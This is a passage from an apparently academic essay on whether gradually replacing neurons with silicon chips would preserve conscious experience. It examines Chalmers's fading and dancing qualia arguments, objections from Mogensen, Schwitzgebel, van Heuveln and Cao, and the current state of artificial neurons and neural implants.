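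Schwitzgebel thinks that consciousness probably does not require a biology very like ours, for a reason unrelated to Joe. The universe is so large that other species with sophisticated behaviour have probably evolved, and they are unlikely to share the fine details of human neurobiology. It would be suspiciously lucky if humans were conscious and all of those species were not. As he says, this doesn't show that silicon chips can be conscious, because all the conscious species might share some feature that chips lack.

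### What would follow if the argument were sound

Even if the fading qualia argument is sound, it supports only part of organizational invariance, because it shows that a silicon isomorph has rich experience but not that it has the same kind of experience as the original person. If the isomorph saw blue where the person sees red, the systems between them could have intermediate colour experiences. Each could still be right that its colours were vivid and that it could tell the shades apart, so none would be wrong about its experience in the way Joe is. To rule this out, Chalmers uses a separate argument about switching back and forth between neurons and chips. He at first thought the switching argument was the stronger of the two, but according to Mogensen he has since changed his mind.

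Organizational invariance is a conditional claim about what a silicon isomorph of a brain would experience if it existed, so the fading qualia argument would not show that anyone can build one. Mogensen points out that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed no isomorph of a brain except one made of neurons, glia and similar cells. Chalmers sees no reason in principle why an artificial neuron should be impossible, but he agrees that if silicon could not do what neurons do, silicon systems would have no bearing on his principle. Schwitzgebel doubts that replacement parts could ever be so exact. If Ruth's surgeon offered her an artificial visual cortex that only roughly matched her own, the surgeon could not use the argument to assure her that she would go on seeing.

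## Whether consciousness could end suddenly or have a blurred boundary

Someone who thinks silicon cannot feel could avoid defending the possibility of Joe by saying that experience stops all at once somewhere between the original man and Robot, or by looking for a way it might end without either stopping abruptly or becoming fainter.

### A sudden end

Chalmers uses the term "suddenly disappearing qualia" for the possibility that consciousness ends abruptly during gradual replacement. A man watching a game sees bright red, a surgeon replaces one more of his neurons with a chip, and he experiences nothing. Chalmers objects that this would require "brute discontinuities" in the laws of nature. In every fundamental law discovered so far, a small enough change in one quantity makes only a small change in the quantities that depend on it. The point at which consciousness ended would also be arbitrary.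 There is no reason to place it at 50 percent neural tissue rather than 25 percent, and if the surgeon replaced the critical neuron in stages, a few molecules would make the difference between a full field of experience and none.

He also finds it bizarre that switching back and forth between that neuron and its chip could turn the man's experience on and off. This objection carries less weight, because Mogensen points to evidence that ordinary consciousness may come in separate frames, with gaps that people don't notice because they aren't conscious during them.

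Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) point out in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that, outside quantum physics, even changes that seem abrupt pass through intermediate states on close inspection. Examples include water freezing at 0°C and a beam snapping under a slowly growing load. Chalmers says the same of systems in which a tiny cause has a large effect. If the vividness of experience also passed through intermediate values on its way to zero, someone like Joe, with faded experience, would exist after all.

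Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, think this reasoning misses something. In their model, H is the vividness of a person's experience and L stands for the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. Vividness changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

and settles where the right-hand side is zero. When L is 0, a vivid experience settles at H = 1. When L is −0.2 it settles at about 0.85, and when L is −0.25 at about 0.71. Below −0.25 there is no level above zero where it can settle, so it falls all the way to zero. Losing one more neuron could therefore take someone from fairly vivid experience to none, although the equation itself contains no jump. Sebastián and Martínez argue that what matters about such a system is usually where it settles, because it spends most of its time there.

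Mogensen replies that they give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. H also still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero. Only the stability of a level changes abruptly, and stability is not an amount of anything. The equation also doesn't determine whether the fall is quick, because a unit of time in it could be a millisecond or a year. Just past the threshold, the fall is very slow at first. With L at −0.26, H drops by only about 0.007 per unit of time as it passes 0.71. The model does show that smooth laws allow a collapse, but the person would still be in Joe's condition throughout it.

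### Mogensen's argument from vagueness

Mogensen's own reply is meant for people who believe that consciousness is a kind of activity in neural tissue, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. It relies on indeterminacy. For example, a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs would not settle the question.

1. A person's whole experience at a moment is a single pattern of activity spanning the brain. For the man at the game, one such pattern includes the colours, the noise and the headache.
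2. Swapping neurons for chips does not turn this pattern into a different one, because the chips keep the overall activity the same. Only the material changes.
3. It is vague how much of the material has to be neural for the pattern to count as brain activity.
4. So partway along the series it is indeterminate whether the man still has his original experience.
5. No other brain-wide pattern has taken its place, so he determinately has no other experience, such as one of pale pink uniforms and a distant rumble.
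6. Once too little neural tissue is left, he determinately has no experience at all.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which people replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle is standing there, but there is definitely never a bronze of some other philosopher.

Suppose, for example, that the acceptable definitions of a brain set the minimum share of neural tissue anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, and that none is more correct than the rest. Mogensen uses supervaluationism for illustration, a theory of vagueness on which a statement is true if it holds on every acceptable cut-off, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither.

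| Neural tissue left | He has the original experience | He has some other experience | He has any experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | True | False | True |
| 50 percent | Neither | False | Neither |
| 20 percent | False | False | False |

At 60 percent, the system still counts as a brain under three-quarters of the cut-offs, at 50 percent under half of them, and at 40 percent under a quarter. If these shares measure how true it is that the man has his original experience, then it gradually becomes less true that he has it, but the uniforms never look pink to him.

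At 50 percent, the man still says that the uniforms are bright red. He isn't making Joe's mistake, because it isn't true that he sees a duller colour, but he may be wrong if he insists that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen considers this a minor problem, since Robot already makes a worse mistake, and the evidence that people judge their experiences well comes from people who are clearly conscious.

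The same reply works more directly against the simple sorites version of the argument. Chalmers does not use this version, but *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets it out.

Mogensen acknowledges that supervaluationism has an awkward consequence. It is not true of any particular neuron that replacing it ends the man's experience, because only a few cut-offs fall at that neuron. But on every cut-off, replacing some neuron ends his experience, so it is true that there is such a neuron. Epistemicists instead think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, there is one neuron whose replacement turns a brain into something else, and the man's vivid experience would end when it is replaced.

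Mogensen therefore also argues that consciousness could end suddenly. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. The writing fades, but the last readable line still describes the socks as just as bright as the first line does. Experience also represents the world in a certain way. Its physical basis could degrade while the experience went on representing bright red uniforms, until nothing was left to represent them.

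The man would be unlikely to notice this. People who try to attend to their experience of a blue sky mostly end up attending to the blue of the sky, and what the man's experience represents would not have changed.

The analogy helps answer the charge of arbitrariness, because consciousness would end where the brain ran out, and no special law would be needed. It is less convincing when only a few faint marks are left on the page, because whether they are a sentence depends partly on what readers can make out and are willing to count as one. Many people will find it hard to believe that whether a man is in pain could depend on a similar judgement about what to call a brain. Someone already convinced that pain is brain activity can answer this objection, but the analogy doesn't give an undecided reader an answer.

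### Whether consciousness can be borderline

In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, Schwitzgebel (2023) defends the idea that there are cases between having experience and having none. Hazy experiences don't count as such cases, because they are still definitely experiences. For example, someone who pictures a speckled hen without picturing a definite number of speckles is still definitely picturing a hen.

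Chalmers and Searle both reject borderline cases of consciousness. *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2021) describes the usual objection, which is that anyone who tries to imagine being in a borderline state ends up imagining some experience, and so a state that isn't borderline. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* compares consciousness to a light, since "a dim light is still a definite light". But the demand to imagine a borderline state may be unfair, because, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out, it asks for one definite thing it is like to be in that state when there is no such thing. Failing to imagine it is therefore poor evidence that borderline cases are impossible.

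Schwitzgebel argues by elimination that there are borderline cases of consciousness. The alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems. Most people reject the first two. A sharp line is hard to believe in because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, he suggests that a signal that only partly enters a system's global workspace might be neither determinately conscious nor determinately nonconscious. Mogensen adds that evolution also makes a sharp line look unlikely, since it led from single cells to humans by small steps.

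This is a good argument that borderline consciousness exists somewhere, perhaps in jellyfish or lizards. It gives less support to the idea that borderline cases would exist between the original man and Robot. A jellyfish shares much less information within its nervous system than a person does, but every system in the replacement series shares exactly as much as the original man's brain. These systems differ only in material, so a reader who doubts that material matters to consciousness has no reason to expect borderline cases among them.

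Mogensen's purpose is mainly defensive, though, and his reply seems to hold up well if vague words have no hidden exact boundaries. The term "brain activity" is obviously vague, so in that case anyone who insists that consciousness is never vague has almost assumed that it isn't brain activity.

### Replacing only the visual areas

The numbers above give every neuron equal weight. Suppose a surgeon replaces all of Ruth's neurons that carry visual information, and no others. A believer in substrate dependence would naturally expect her to lose her visual experience and keep her other experiences, such as hearing and headaches. But she would still insist that she could see. This would put her in Joe's position, and Mogensen accepts that Chalmers's argument would then be as strong as before.

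To avoid this, he relies on phenomenal holism, the view that a person's whole experience at a moment is more basic than its parts. Someone drinking tea may feel its warmth, taste a cake and remember a town, all as parts of one experience. Under holism, each of these parts is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. The rival view, atomism, holds that the parts can be conscious on their own and that the brain then joins them together.

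If holism is true, and experience is brain activity, Ruth cannot lose just her visual experience in this way. Her brain-wide pattern still includes visual information, which the chips now supply. If the pattern counts as brain activity, she has the whole original experience, including sight. If it does not, she has no experience at all. (This does not mean that people with damage to the visual cortex secretly see, or that they feel nothing. Their brain-wide pattern has no visual information in it, so it is a different pattern.)

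The consequences are strange. If visual neurons made up a quarter of Ruth's neural tissue and surgeons replaced only those, the remaining 75 percent would be enough on every cut-off from 30 to 70 percent. She would definitely still see, even though her visual areas were made entirely of silicon. If surgeons instead replaced everything except her hearing areas, and these made up 20 percent, she would definitely hear nothing, even though every neuron that handles sound was alive and firing normally. People who accept substrate dependence usually think that neurons can produce feeling and chips cannot, so they may not welcome either result. For a patient, a single implant might not affect consciousness at all, and the risk would depend on the total amount of tissue replaced.

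In a working-paper version of his article, Mogensen called the need for holism the greatest weakness of his reply. Chalmers cannot easily press this objection, because he accepts holism himself, with some caveats. Holism also explains why the experiences a person has at one moment are unified. Local theories such as Lamme's count against holism, but Chalmers gains little by appealing to them because they also weaken his premise about introspection.

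He would need a reason to reject holism that did not also undermine this premise. Mogensen mentions a possible one from the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, but thinks his own version of holism is modest enough to avoid it. Block, perhaps the best-known defender of a biological theory, cannot use the reply either, because he favours a local account and challenges the premise directly.

### Less experience of the same quality

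In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom proposes another way for experience to run out. He argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one. Otherwise there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in severe pain, since the copy would add no suffering. So the amount of an experience can double while its quality stays the same.

Bostrom then argues that the amount of experience can also be a fraction. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines building it from parts that each give the right output 99 percent of the time. Very occasionally, by luck, every part will give the right output throughout a run. He then imagines similar lucky runs on less and less reliable parts, ending with parts whose outputs are random. The first computer runs the program, while the last only produces a sequence that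 happens to match it. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability, and suggests that there might instead be a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85.

If Joe's experience shrank in this way, his reds would stay bright and his headache would hurt just as much, but there would be less of each experience, just as there is less pain when one of two people in identical pain stops feeling it. Joe would notice no change in quality because there would be none, so he would not be wrong about what his experience was like. Unlike Mogensen's man at 50 percent, he would have a definite amount of experience, although Bostrom allows that someone could instead describe such cases as indeterminate.

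Mogensen objects that this leaves the end of the series unexplained. If every reduction preserves the quality of the experience, then Robot is conscious too. If the quality is preserved only until the last step, vivid experience disappears suddenly, and Bostrom never disputes Chalmers's case against that. The second option may be less damaging than it sounds, because if only a billionth of the original quantity of experience remained before the last step, the experience could end without a large drop in quantity.

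A more serious problem is that Bostrom's example gives no reason to expect Joe to lose any consciousness. Its fractional quantities of experience come from a computer's unreliable parts, but Joe's chips do exactly what his neurons did. The example also assumes that a computer can be conscious, so anyone who believes in substrate dependence and uses the idea of fractional experience still has to explain why replacing a neuron with a perfectly reliable chip would reduce the quantity of experience.

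## The dancing qualia argument

The fading qualia argument does not rule out inverted qualia, in which a silicon isomorph has experiences as rich as the original person's but sees, for example, blue where the person sees red. Chalmers uses the dancing qualia argument to rule out this possibility.

### Ten steps from red to blue

Suppose that a man and his silicon isomorph look at the same apple, and the man sees red while the isomorph sees blue. Chalmers imagines the systems between them, in which chips have replaced 10 percent of the brain, 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent. The colour could change in any way along the series, perhaps passing through purple or through colours that no human has ever seen. Chalmers needs only two neighbouring systems whose experiences differ enough that a person who had both would notice.

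There must be such a pair. Suppose a hundred just-noticeable differences lie between red and blue. The ten steps together must cover at least that distance, and more if they detour through other colours, so at least one step must cover ten or more differences.

The reasoning fails if the experiences at the two ends are very similar. Dark red and a slightly darker red might be ten unnoticeable steps apart, and Chalmers accepts that his argument can't rule out such a mild inversion. He thinks it would be odd if the laws of nature allowed tiny inversions but no larger ones. He also points out that colour experience may depend mostly on one small area of the visual cortex, in which case replacing that area would produce the whole inversion in a single step.

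### The switch

Suppose the man and a system called Bill are such a pair. Bill has chips in one small region where the man has neurons, and Bill sees blue. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in the man's head as a backup. The copy and the man's own neurons in that region receive the same signals from the rest of his brain, so their states continue to match, but a switch determines which of the two circuits sends signals back.

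At first the neural circuit is in use and the man sees red. The silicon circuit affects nothing else in his brain, so Chalmers treats it as irrelevant to what the man sees. When someone flips the switch, the man becomes physically the same as Bill, apart from a piece of idle tissue. Bill sees blue, so the man should too. If someone flips the switch back and forth, red and blue will "dance" before his eyes.

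Yet he notices nothing, because the rest of his brain receives exactly the signals it would have received if nobody had touched the switch. As with Searle's patient, he can't exclaim or even silently think that his colours have just changed, because either would require some neuron to fire differently. So a rational man stares straight at an apple and doesn't notice his experience of it change from red to blue. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than organizational invariance.

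The switch can also be used to argue against the view that a silicon isomorph has no experience. Somewhere in the series between the man and Robot, there would be two neighbouring systems, one with vivid experiences and the other with dull ones, for example, and a switch could alternate between them. This version is most persuasive if the man has some experience in both positions. If he had none in one position, his failure to notice would be less strange, because ordinary consciousness may also have gaps that people don't notice, as Mogensen mentions.

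Other writers have used the case against particular theories. Following Cerullo, *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) uses it against integrated information theory, which holds that two devices that do the same job can differ in consciousness because of how they are physically built. The paper describes an imaginary woman, Mary, with a switch between part of her visual cortex and a device that does the same job.

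The switch can't rule out every possibility. A circuit from a much faster isomorph would have to be slowed down to work in the man's head, which leaves open whether speed itself affects the colour he sees. A switch also can't change anyone's past, so it doesn't rule out that people born in the Southern Hemisphere see green where their physical twins born in the north see red. Chalmers considers both ideas coherent but arbitrary. Inversions at the unattended edge of vision might also go unnoticed, but then the colour would presumably have to flip back whenever the man paid attention to it.

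### Molecules that come and go

Someone could accept that experience can change unnoticed, but Chalmers warns that this would have consequences for ordinary brains. Their molecules constantly move and change while the neurons keep doing the same jobs. Survival depends on those jobs, so there is evolutionary pressure to keep them stable. There is no such pressure to stabilise physical details that make no difference to what the neurons do. If such details affect colour experience, the colours everyone experiences might already be changing from moment to moment. People dismiss this because they assume they would notice, but anyone who accepts that experience can change unnoticed has given up that assumption.

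This is a serious problem for someone who thinks that any physical detail might matter. It is less serious for someone who thinks that experience requires living neural tissue, because a neuron is still a living neuron after ordinary turnover exchanges one potassium ion for another. Chalmers replies that function is the only principled place to draw a line, but the line between living cells and silicon is not obviously less principled, even if it is vague. However, someone who thinks that experience requires living tissue can no longer cite the fact that their colours seem steady as evidence that they are.

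### Whether failing to notice is so strange

People miss large changes surprisingly often. *Consciousness is not what it seems* (Frankish, 2025) describes a picture of a street in which a car changes colour. If the screen flickers at that moment, or the viewer's eyes are moving, the viewer will probably miss the change. Psychologists call this change blindness. It makes the case of the man with the switch somewhat less shocking, but his case is different. The flicker keeps the car's change from drawing attention, and viewers usually find it eventually. The man is already attending to the apple, and would never find the change however long he looked.

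Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, objects that the man can't reveal a difference because Chalmers stipulates that the two circuits have the same inputs and outputs: "you get out of a premise what you put into it". He compares feeling to heat. A computer simulation of a furnace doesn't warm a real house, and a simulation of a brain may likewise lack feeling, though missing feeling is harder to detect than a cold house.

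The man's silence is no evidence that his experience stayed the same, but Chalmers relies instead on how implausible it is that a rational, attentive person would be unaware of such a change. Harnad writes that only the person having the experience could detect the change, and that he could do nothing about it. That person would be in the same position as Searle's horrified patient, which raises the same problem of where his horrified thoughts could be.

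The objection is stronger if it doesn't assume secret awareness. Schwitzgebel's example of the introspection module applies to the switch case as well as to Joe, because the module would receive the same signal from either circuit.

Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, argues that the man might notice something. If brain activity is partly random, the two circuits could drift into slightly different states. A film that alternates frames from two slightly different videos can look wrong even when each video looks fine, and the man might notice the switching in the same way. However, switching between two sets of living neurons with independent noise would produce the same effect, so he would be noticing the noise and not the change from red to blue. Engineers could also remove the mismatch by copying the active circuit's state into the idle one just before each switch.

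### A change that nobody experiences

The most detailed criticism comes from van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*. They agree that it is very implausible that someone could see colours dance and report no change. But they deny that the switch would produce such a person, because experience can change without anyone experiencing the change. If a woman who sees an apple as red leaves a room, and another woman who sees it as blue comes in, the experience in the room has changed, but neither woman has experienced a change.

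Van Heuveln and colleagues call the man Bob and name the two systems that the switch alternates between. CarboBob is Bob's body and brain with the original visual cortex active. SiliBob is the same body and the rest of the same brain, with a silicon visual cortex active. Flipping the switch makes the reports come from SiliBob instead of CarboBob. To reach an absurd result, Chalmers has to show that the newly connected system experiences a change, and van Heuveln and colleagues say that he only assumes it. They suspect that the case tempts readers to picture a little viewer in the rest of Bob's brain, watching the colours that the visual cortex supplies. There is no such viewer, because the visual cortex is part of the system that sees.

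One way to develop this is to say that CarboBob and SiliBob are different people. Van Heuveln and colleagues consider that view as reasonable as saying there is one person, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Chalmers had seen a similar difficulty, and says the switch should not replace as much as half the brain, because flipping it might then create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. He thinks this risk is small if the switch replaces no more than perhaps 20 or 25 percent of the brain.

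He seems to be right about a small circuit. Suppose Bob has a headache and is halfway through a sentence when someone flips the switch. The tissue that produces the headache hasn't changed, and neither has most of the tissue that produces the sentence, so it is hard to believe that somebody else has taken over both. Anyone who believes it should also expect an artificial visual cortex to replace Ruth with another person, which would be much worse than inverted colours.

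### Remembering the apple as blue

Van Heuveln and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on counting people. To notice a change, Bob has to compare what he sees now with what he saw a moment ago. They think people recall a visual experience by running some of the same visual mechanisms again. The switch exchanges the part of the brain containing the mechanisms that give colours their felt quality. SiliBob therefore sees a blue apple and remembers a blue one, and as far as he can tell it has always looked that way. When the switch goes back, CarboBob sees red and remembers red. Even if another part of the brain had stored the word "red", that wouldn't help Bob notice the change, because SiliBob uses that word for what he sees now.

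They also imagine a switch that instantly replaces Bob's whole brain with a silicon copy and destroys the old one. The copy would be in the same state if there had never been an earlier brain, so it could not experience a change from red. They argue that the same holds when the switch replaces only the visual cortex. Any experience of change would need a physical basis in SiliBob, but his physical state is what it would have been if he had been connected all along.

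This explains how a rational man could miss the change. He is right about how the apple looks now and misremembers only how it looked before, and he has no independent record to check. But the explanation depends on a particular account of memory, and accepting it means accepting that someone's memory of a colour could be completely wrong even a second later. Chalmers lists the article in *Responses to articles on my work* among those he "may or may not respond to", and does not answer it there.

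A defender of the argument could change the case so that it doesn't depend on memory. Suppose that the switch controls only the tissue for the left half of Bob's visual field, and that he is looking at a plain red wall. After the flip, the left half of the wall should look blue to him while the right half still looks red, yet he sincerely says that the wall is all one colour. His mistake doesn't involve memory, and a single system has both experiences, so distinguishing CarboBob from SiliBob no longer helps the objector.

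The revised case has its own weaknesses. It still assumes that a rational person with some chips in his brain would judge his present experience correctly, which critics of the fading qualia argument dispute. Someone who accepts the holism that Mogensen relies on could also deny that swapping part of the visual tissue would change only half of the scene.

### Why the ranking may have changed

In 1995 Chalmers thought that dancing qualia made the stronger argument, even against the possibility of absent experience. He called them "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than fading qualia, because the change is sudden and happens right in front of the person. Joe, the subject of the fading qualia case, is out of touch with his experience, but he doesn't have to miss such a dramatic change.

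According to Mogensen, he had reversed the ranking by 2010. Mogensen does not say why, but the problem about memory would be a good reason. It could explain why Bob misses the change without making him wrong about anything he is experiencing now. No similar explanation works for Joe, who is wrong about a headache he has at this moment. If the later ranking is right, the case that silicon would preserve the character of experience is weaker than the case that it would preserve experience at all. Ruth would then have more reason to expect to see the cherry than to expect it to still look red.

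## Whether an artificial part can do all that a neuron does

The arguments about fading and dancing qualia assume a chip that does exactly what a neuron did. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) doubts that anyone could build such a chip. If she is right, someone considering a real implant needs to know what happens when a chip only approximates the neuron it replaces.

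### Why function limits the choice of material

Philosophers have often assumed that very different materials could do the brain's job. In 1967 Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with different physical makeups share some psychological properties. Cao treats this as an empirical claim, and thinks forty years of neuroscience have made it look much less likely. The more exactly a job is specified, the fewer materials can do it. Almost anything heavy can hold a door open, but few materials are clear, flexible, harmless to the eye and permeable to oxygen, as a contact lens must be.

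Cao gives the example of a green brain. The brain's colour plays no part in how it works, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green functional duplicate is probably impossible. A silicon duplicate might be impossible for the same reason, even if consciousness depends only on functional organization.

This differs from substrate dependence, and Cao says that this part of her argument is compatible with organizational invariance. She asks only whether anything other than living tissue can have the brain's functional organization. In Schwitzgebel's summary, an exact substitute for a neuron would probably have to be another biological neuron. Mazviita Chirimuuta reached a similar conclusion in 2024. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes her as saying that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a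 duplicate".

### What a substitute would have to reproduce

Suppose an engineer wants to replace one neuron in Ruth's visual cortex. The simplest replacement, a chip that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold, would leave out most of what the cell does.

The chip would have to fire at the right moment. A signal travelling along a thin nerve fibre at one metre per second takes a millisecond to cover a millimetre, so the lengths of a neuron's branches affect when its signals arrive. The next cell may fire if two signals arrive together but not if they arrive a few milliseconds apart. The order in which two cells fire also affects whether the connection between them grows stronger or weaker.

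A living neuron's response depends on its tens of thousands of ion channels, pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. These channels are of different kinds and are sensitive to different chemicals. The cell may also be the wrong unit to copy. Cao notes that a single branch can produce local spikes and release chemical messengers nearby, with little or no effect on the cell body. A chip that copied only the cell's main output would not reproduce this activity.

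Some signals don't travel along the wiring. Nitric oxide, a small molecule that neurons produce, passes through cell membranes and acts on the machinery inside nearby cells. *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) quotes Ned Block, who adds that chemical messengers seep slowly into the fluid between cells and that many kinds of molecule pass directly from one neuron to another through channels called gap junctions. ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, also acts as a signal between them.

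The amount of blood that arrives and the chemicals it carries matter too. Star-shaped glial cells called astrocytes wrap their ends around the brain's blood vessels, which change width to regulate blood flow. In her doctoral thesis, *The Hemo-Neural Hypothesis*, Cao proposed that astrocytes and neurons respond to the resulting physical changes around them. Astrocytes also influence neurons in other ways, and researchers have shown that in fruit flies they directly control startle responses and movement in response to chemicals.

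Many events change a neuron without making it fire. A signal in the morning might alter the cell's internal chemistry so that it responds more strongly in the afternoon. Cao therefore counts internal changes as part of a neuron's output. A chip would not be a full substitute if it matched every spike for an hour but then failed to change as the cell would have.

None of these tasks looks impossible on its own. Chalmers already allows for chemical converters and artificial glial cells, and an engineer could add a nitric oxide sensor.

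The difficulty is doing all of this at once, at the right speed and in the available space. Simulating even a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Cao suggests that the laws of nature might rule out some simulations within the time and space a brain allows, even if those simulations are possible in theory. Block also thinks that some of the signalling may be impossible to simulate in real time in a small space, although he sets this aside in his argument against Chalmers.

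Speed is also central to Parra's argument in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* (2025), which compares a slow substitute to a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds to do it. Parra adds that the brain's electric fields affect how neurons behave. Mitchell Porter, who favours a quantum theory of consciousness, replied that such processes only mean that a simulation has to be more detailed than people used to think.

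Porter's reply is fair but limited. Cao's evidence shows that copying spikes is not enough, but it doesn't show how much more detail an engineer would have to copy. Chalmers requires only enough detail to determine everything a person is disposed to do, and nobody knows whether that includes every ion channel. The claim that only a neuron can replace a neuron is therefore a reasonable guess, and the case for it gets stronger the more closely the replacement has to match the original.

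### Chalmers's reply and the patient's question

Cao's argument doesn't count against organizational invariance, because the principle doesn't require that a silicon isomorph of a brain can exist. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers calls that an open question. He also considers that a silicon part might not have enough room to do its work. He replies that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some other pairs of systems. An objector would then have to say that the principle holds for those systems and fails for the rest, which seems arbitrary.

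This protects the principle, but it could then imply little about machines. If only living neurons can do what neurons do, believers in organizational invariance and believers in substrate dependence might agree about every brain part that anyone could build. Cao accepts that rival theories of mind might converge in this way, agreeing about which actual systems have minds but for different reasons.

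Suppose Ruth's surgeon offers her an artificial visual cortex that handles timing and ordinary chemical messengers well but ignores nitric oxide and blood flow. It isn't an isomorph of her own cortex, so the principle gives her no reason to expect either sight or blindness.

Ruth needs a further assumption, that a small difference in functional organization makes at most a small difference to experience. This is plausible, but someone would have to specify which differences count as small. An engineer who judged the device by how well it recognises objects might consider the missing nitric oxide trivial. But if nitric oxide affected experience in a way that the test didn't measure, the device would be a poor match.

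### How close a match would have to be

Godfrey-Smith thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no sense. Two systems can be more or less similar in what they do, but they always differ in some finer detail, such as a process that takes a millisecond longer. These differences would accumulate during gradual replacement. He concludes that there is no reason to believe experience would be unaffected, and that the changes could include fading.

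In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argued that a close approximation of a neuron is as good as the neuron itself, because living brains never do exactly the same thing twice. If consciousness required an exact match, nobody would stay conscious for long. Random noise makes a neuron's response vary within a range. A chip whose response falls within that range does something the neuron might have done anyway, so it performs as well as the neuron reliably could.

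Staying within a neuron's normal range of variation is a good test of a single response, but it is less reassuring for a large number of them. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes on average in response to a flash of light, and nearly always between 8 and 12, with a standard deviation of about 1. A chip that always fires 12 stays within that range. If another cell adds up the signals from 1,000 such neurons, and they vary independently, it receives about 10,000 spikes, with a standard deviation of only about 32 (the square root of 1,000). From 1,000 of the chips it would receive 12,000, a total that the living tissue would practically never produce, even though each chip stays within the normal range.

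An artificial substitute would have to match the neuron's average response and the way it varies, including any tendency to vary with its neighbours. A brain can tolerate the kinds of noise it normally produces, but a consistent error of the same size may be much more harmful because it doesn't average out.

Godfrey-Smith himself answers the noise argument by saying that the rules by which a neuron responds keep changing because of its activity and other processes in the body. Comparing one operation with another misses these effects, which build up over time. But two living copies of the same brain would also drift apart because of noise, so it would be unreasonable to demand that Ruth's brain develop with the implant exactly as it would have without it. A fairer standard is that her brain should stay within the range of ways it could have developed without the implant. A chip that never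 learned would eventually fail to meet even this standard, however well it performed on the day of the surgery.

Living systems also correct many disturbances. Cao quotes Chirimuuta's comparison with a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while the air in it constantly changes. On this view, the patterns that matter in a brain may be larger than single cells, and an artificial part could preserve them despite differing from the original in many small ways. Chirimuuta thinks such patterns could exist in more than one material, but Cao is more doubtful.

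The fading qualia argument withstands the lack of a perfect match better than Godfrey-Smith suggests. Suppose Joe's chips make him speak a few milliseconds late. If he sees pale pink while he praises the bright red uniforms, he is as wrong as he would be with perfect chips, and the delay doesn't explain his mistake. Chalmers could therefore restate the argument for approximate copies, as long as their errors were too small to change what people say about their experiences. It would still depend on the disputed premise that Joe can judge his own experience correctly, and it wouldn't cover a cruder implant that changed what Ruth said.

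### Artificial neurons

Engineers have been copying the electrical behaviour of neurons for decades. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a circuit that Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas presented in 1991. Given an input current, it fired in the same pattern as a neuron from the neocortex, but with voltages roughly ten times as large. Large systems now under construction, such as SpiNNaker2, have up to 10 million hardware neurons, about the number of neurons in a zebrafish brain, though each hardware neuron may be very simple.

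Many newer designs use memristors, components whose conductivity changes with the current that has flowed through them. *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* describes one in which clusters of silver atoms drift between two electrodes and form a conducting thread, which then breaks again. Researchers compared the device's activity with recordings from three areas of the cortex in awake macaques. By adjusting the voltage, temperature or surrounding circuit, they could make a single device imitate the irregular firing of neurons in each area. But a device can match a neuron's general style of firing without responding to particular signals from particular neighbours, as the neuron in Ruth's brain has to.

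Other devices exchange signals with living cells. *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* reviews an experiment in which Juzekaeva and colleagues linked two unconnected neurons in slices of rat brain with a memristor made of organic material. Like many natural connections, the artificial one grew stronger with use. At first the memristor's resistance was high, and when the first neuron fired, the second responded too weakly to fire. Repeated stimulation of the first neuron gradually lowered the resistance, and once it had dropped to about half its starting value, the second neuron fired reliably.

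The device replaced a connection between two living neurons. According to *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, such devices still fall short of reproducing key behaviours of natural synapses. Cao also warns that success in a brain slice may not carry over to a patient, because neurons in slices often oscillate in ways they rarely do in a living animal.

Chemistry is another gap. Most artificial synapses respond to light or voltage and cannot sense the biochemical cues that cells use to communicate, as *Aptamer‐Mediated Artificial Synapses for Neuromorphic Modulation of Inflammatory Signaling* points out. In one exception from 2020, Keene and colleagues connected an organic device directly to cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection. This shows that engineers can add a chemical channel, but a single neuron uses many at once.

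### Implants for hearing, sight and memory

Implants in use today take over much larger jobs than a single neuron's, usually at the edge of the nervous system. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, divides it into frequency bands, and sends each band to one of 12 to 22 electrodes in the inner ear, which stimulate the auditory nerve. These electrodes stand in for about 3,500 inner hair cells, which normally pass sound on to the nerve. Even so, many deaf people with an implant can follow a conversation in a quiet room.

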